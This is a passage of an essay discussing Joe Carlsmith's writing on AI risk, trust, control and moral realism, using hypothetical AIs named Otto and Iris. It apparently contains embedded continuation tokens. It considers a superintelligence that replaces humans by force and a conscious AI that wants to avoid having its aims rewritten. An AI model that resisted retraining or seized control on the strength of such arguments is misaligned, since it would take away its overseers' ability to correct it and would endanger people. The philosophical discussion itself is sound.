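That is a very hard test. I trust my dentist to treat my teeth even though I would not give her complete power. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because courts, elections and rivals stop anyone from having complete power. By Carlsmith's standard, we should worry less about whether Iris's values match ours exactly and more about whether anyone could stop Iris if it went wrong.

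One reader of the essay objected that if adding powerful beings with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. In a world of 800 million people, the average person would have ten times the share of power they would have in a world of eight billion, yet few of us would be better off there. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every new mind is a threat. But newcomers make us better off mainly because they trade with us and need our cooperation, and Carlsmith fears that superintelligent machines might need nothing we could offer.

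### The wish to control everything

If nothing outside us deserves trust, we may be tempted to try to control everything. In *When "yang" goes wrong*, Carlsmith discusses an earlier essay by Scott Alexander, who fears that competition will gradually destroy art, love and everything else that doesn't help anyone win. Alexander proposes putting a "Gardener over the entire universe" to protect human values, though he knows that this risks creating another Stalin.

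Carlsmith notices that people who think this way start to resemble the machines they fear. Otto wants all the resources in the universe for its calculations, and the gardener's supporters want them for human flourishing. Carlsmith agrees that this difference in aims matters a great deal. But many tyrants have also said they needed complete power to do good, and he thinks we should remember that this usually ended badly.

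He doesn't recommend that we instead trust whatever wins. Some enthusiasts put their faith in cosmic evolution, but he thinks they aren't thorough enough atheists either, because the strongest thing in the universe might be horrible.

C. S. Lewis objected to control on religious and moral grounds. In *The Abolition of Man*, he imagined a generation with the power to decide what all later people would value. He thought that parents who believe in an objective moral law teach it to their children as old birds teach young ones to fly, while people who don't believe in one can only shape the young to suit themselves, as poultry-keepers do with chickens. He concluded that shaping future people without objective values is tyranny.

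Carlsmith replies that even if Lewis were right, this would be a reason to *hope* for a moral law, not to believe in one. He also thinks Lewis confused deciding who will exist with changing somebody who already does. If the company builds Iris instead of Otto, it has not altered Otto's mind. Nor is Iris a slave just because its makers foresaw that it would choose kindness. Iris would still reason and choose for itself, like a person whose parents hoped she would be kind.

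This is a good defence of choosing between two designs. It is less helpful once a machine exists, and Carlsmith admits that it doesn't settle the ethics of how people train AI. If Otto already existed, was conscious and wanted to stay as it was, rewriting its aims would be much closer to what Lewis feared.

### Gentleness towards strange minds

Carlsmith thinks mistrust should be only part of our attitude to artificial minds. *Gentleness and the artificial Other* compares Treadwell with Craig Foster, a film-maker who dived every day in a kelp forest off South Africa until a wary octopus reached out and touched his hand. Foster was patient and curious, and he had little to fear. Treadwell was right to see bears as fellow creatures but wrong to think they felt the same about him.

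We may have more trouble telling what an AI feels, because engineers train it to seem human. Carlsmith thinks we should be able to see a mind as a fellow creature and as a danger at the same time. Soldiers, for example, sometimes have to fight an enemy who has a wife and an anxious mother at home.

In another essay, Carlsmith tests this attitude on an imaginary group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they spend all their spare money on paperclips and keep boxes of them in their gardens. Most of us would leave them alone, as we do stamp collectors. Then he supposes that they work harder than everyone else and become the most powerful group on Earth by honest means. They will never hurt anyone, and the rest of us will always have plenty, but most of the resources in space will become paperclips.

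Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes it sharply from murder or theft. If Otto threatened to kill us, we could use force against it. If it calculated its primes on its own property, respected everyone's rights, and only competed with us for planets that nobody owns, we could try to reach those planets first, but we could not treat it as an invader.

Carlsmith would also give some AIs a say in the future. Yudkowsky once proposed that a very advanced AI, once people could build it to do this safely, should carry out what human beings would want if they were wiser and better informed. He wanted to include all of humanity, not just the programmers, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith thinks the same fairness would extend to any AIs already living among us whose interests matter, even if their values differ from ours, and that leaving them out only because they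 aren't human would be speciesism. This doesn't oblige anyone to create such AIs, and Yudkowsky advises against creating them until we are much better prepared.

In the last essay of the series, Carlsmith separates love from trust. A father can love his five-year-old son without trusting him with the family's finances. Similarly, a person can love the world, and perhaps the strange minds in it, without expecting either to look after her.

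### Nielsen's optimistic cosmism

Nielsen is also an atheist, but he calls himself an "optimistic cosmist". He agrees that the universe as a whole looks indifferent or hostile, yet he finds it remarkable that small creatures in it can understand its laws and use them to build safe places to live. Immune systems protect bodies, and courts protect citizens. Several billion people will learn to read, have enough to eat and live past seventy. We can easily imagine a universe too chaotic for anyone to manage this.

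Nielsen points out that only creatures in a fairly friendly part of a fairly friendly universe could be around to notice its friendliness. So our own comfort doesn't show that such places are common. He also worries about Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that civilisations may eventually discover a technology that destroys them. If that is true, the knowledge that lets people build safe places would also let them destroy those places. Nielsen says the prospect of artificial superintelligence is making it harder for him to stay optimistic.

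He is unsure whether friendliness is a quirk of mammals, since sharks get by without much of it, or tends to appear wherever creatures compete for long enough, because those that cooperate do well. The second possibility offers some hope that successors would be friendly, but mainly to partners useful to them, just as lions cooperate with one another but eat zebras. Nielsen's optimism gives us a good reason to think that people *could* build Iris, but much less reason to think that they will.

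### If there are moral truths

Yudkowsky and Carlsmith both doubt that there are moral truths independent of what anyone cares about, though Carlsmith is less certain than some deep atheists he knows. Many non-believers think such truths exist. If intelligent beings tend to find them, as they find truths of mathematics, cleverer successors might be better than we are.

Carlsmith considers several versions of this hope. In one, moral truths exist but have no influence on the natural world, including our brains. We would then have no reason to think that evolution had given us the right values, and Otto would be no worse placed than we are. In another, reason can detect moral truths. Otto might then start to wonder what it *ought* to do, discover that friendship matters more than prime numbers, and change its behavior.

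But knowing what is right doesn't guarantee doing it. Many people agree that they should give more to charity and then don't. If machines can be like this too, Otto might know every moral truth and still carry on with its calculations. Carlsmith compares such machines to the demons of Christian tradition, who know about God and rebel anyway.

So the hope depends on three things, and some made-up numbers show how quickly it can shrink. Suppose there is a 50% chance that moral truths exist, a 60% chance that very intelligent machines would find them if they do, and a 50% chance that machines that found them would act on them:

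*0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15*

A 15% chance is worth something, but it is too low to stake lives on. Even someone certain of the first two claims would have only a 50% chance of a good outcome. She would still have a strong reason to build Iris instead of Otto, and to make sure that somebody could stop it.

Machines that found the moral truth and acted on it might still not spare us. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, kill everyone and use the matter in their bodies to produce more happiness. If utilitarianism were true, Otto might give up prime numbers, become perfectly good and replace us, even by force, which Shiller rules out. Anyone who hopes that moral truth will protect human beings from their successors must also hope that it includes a right not to be killed. If they want humanity to continue as well, it may also have to allow some loyalty to one's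 own kind.
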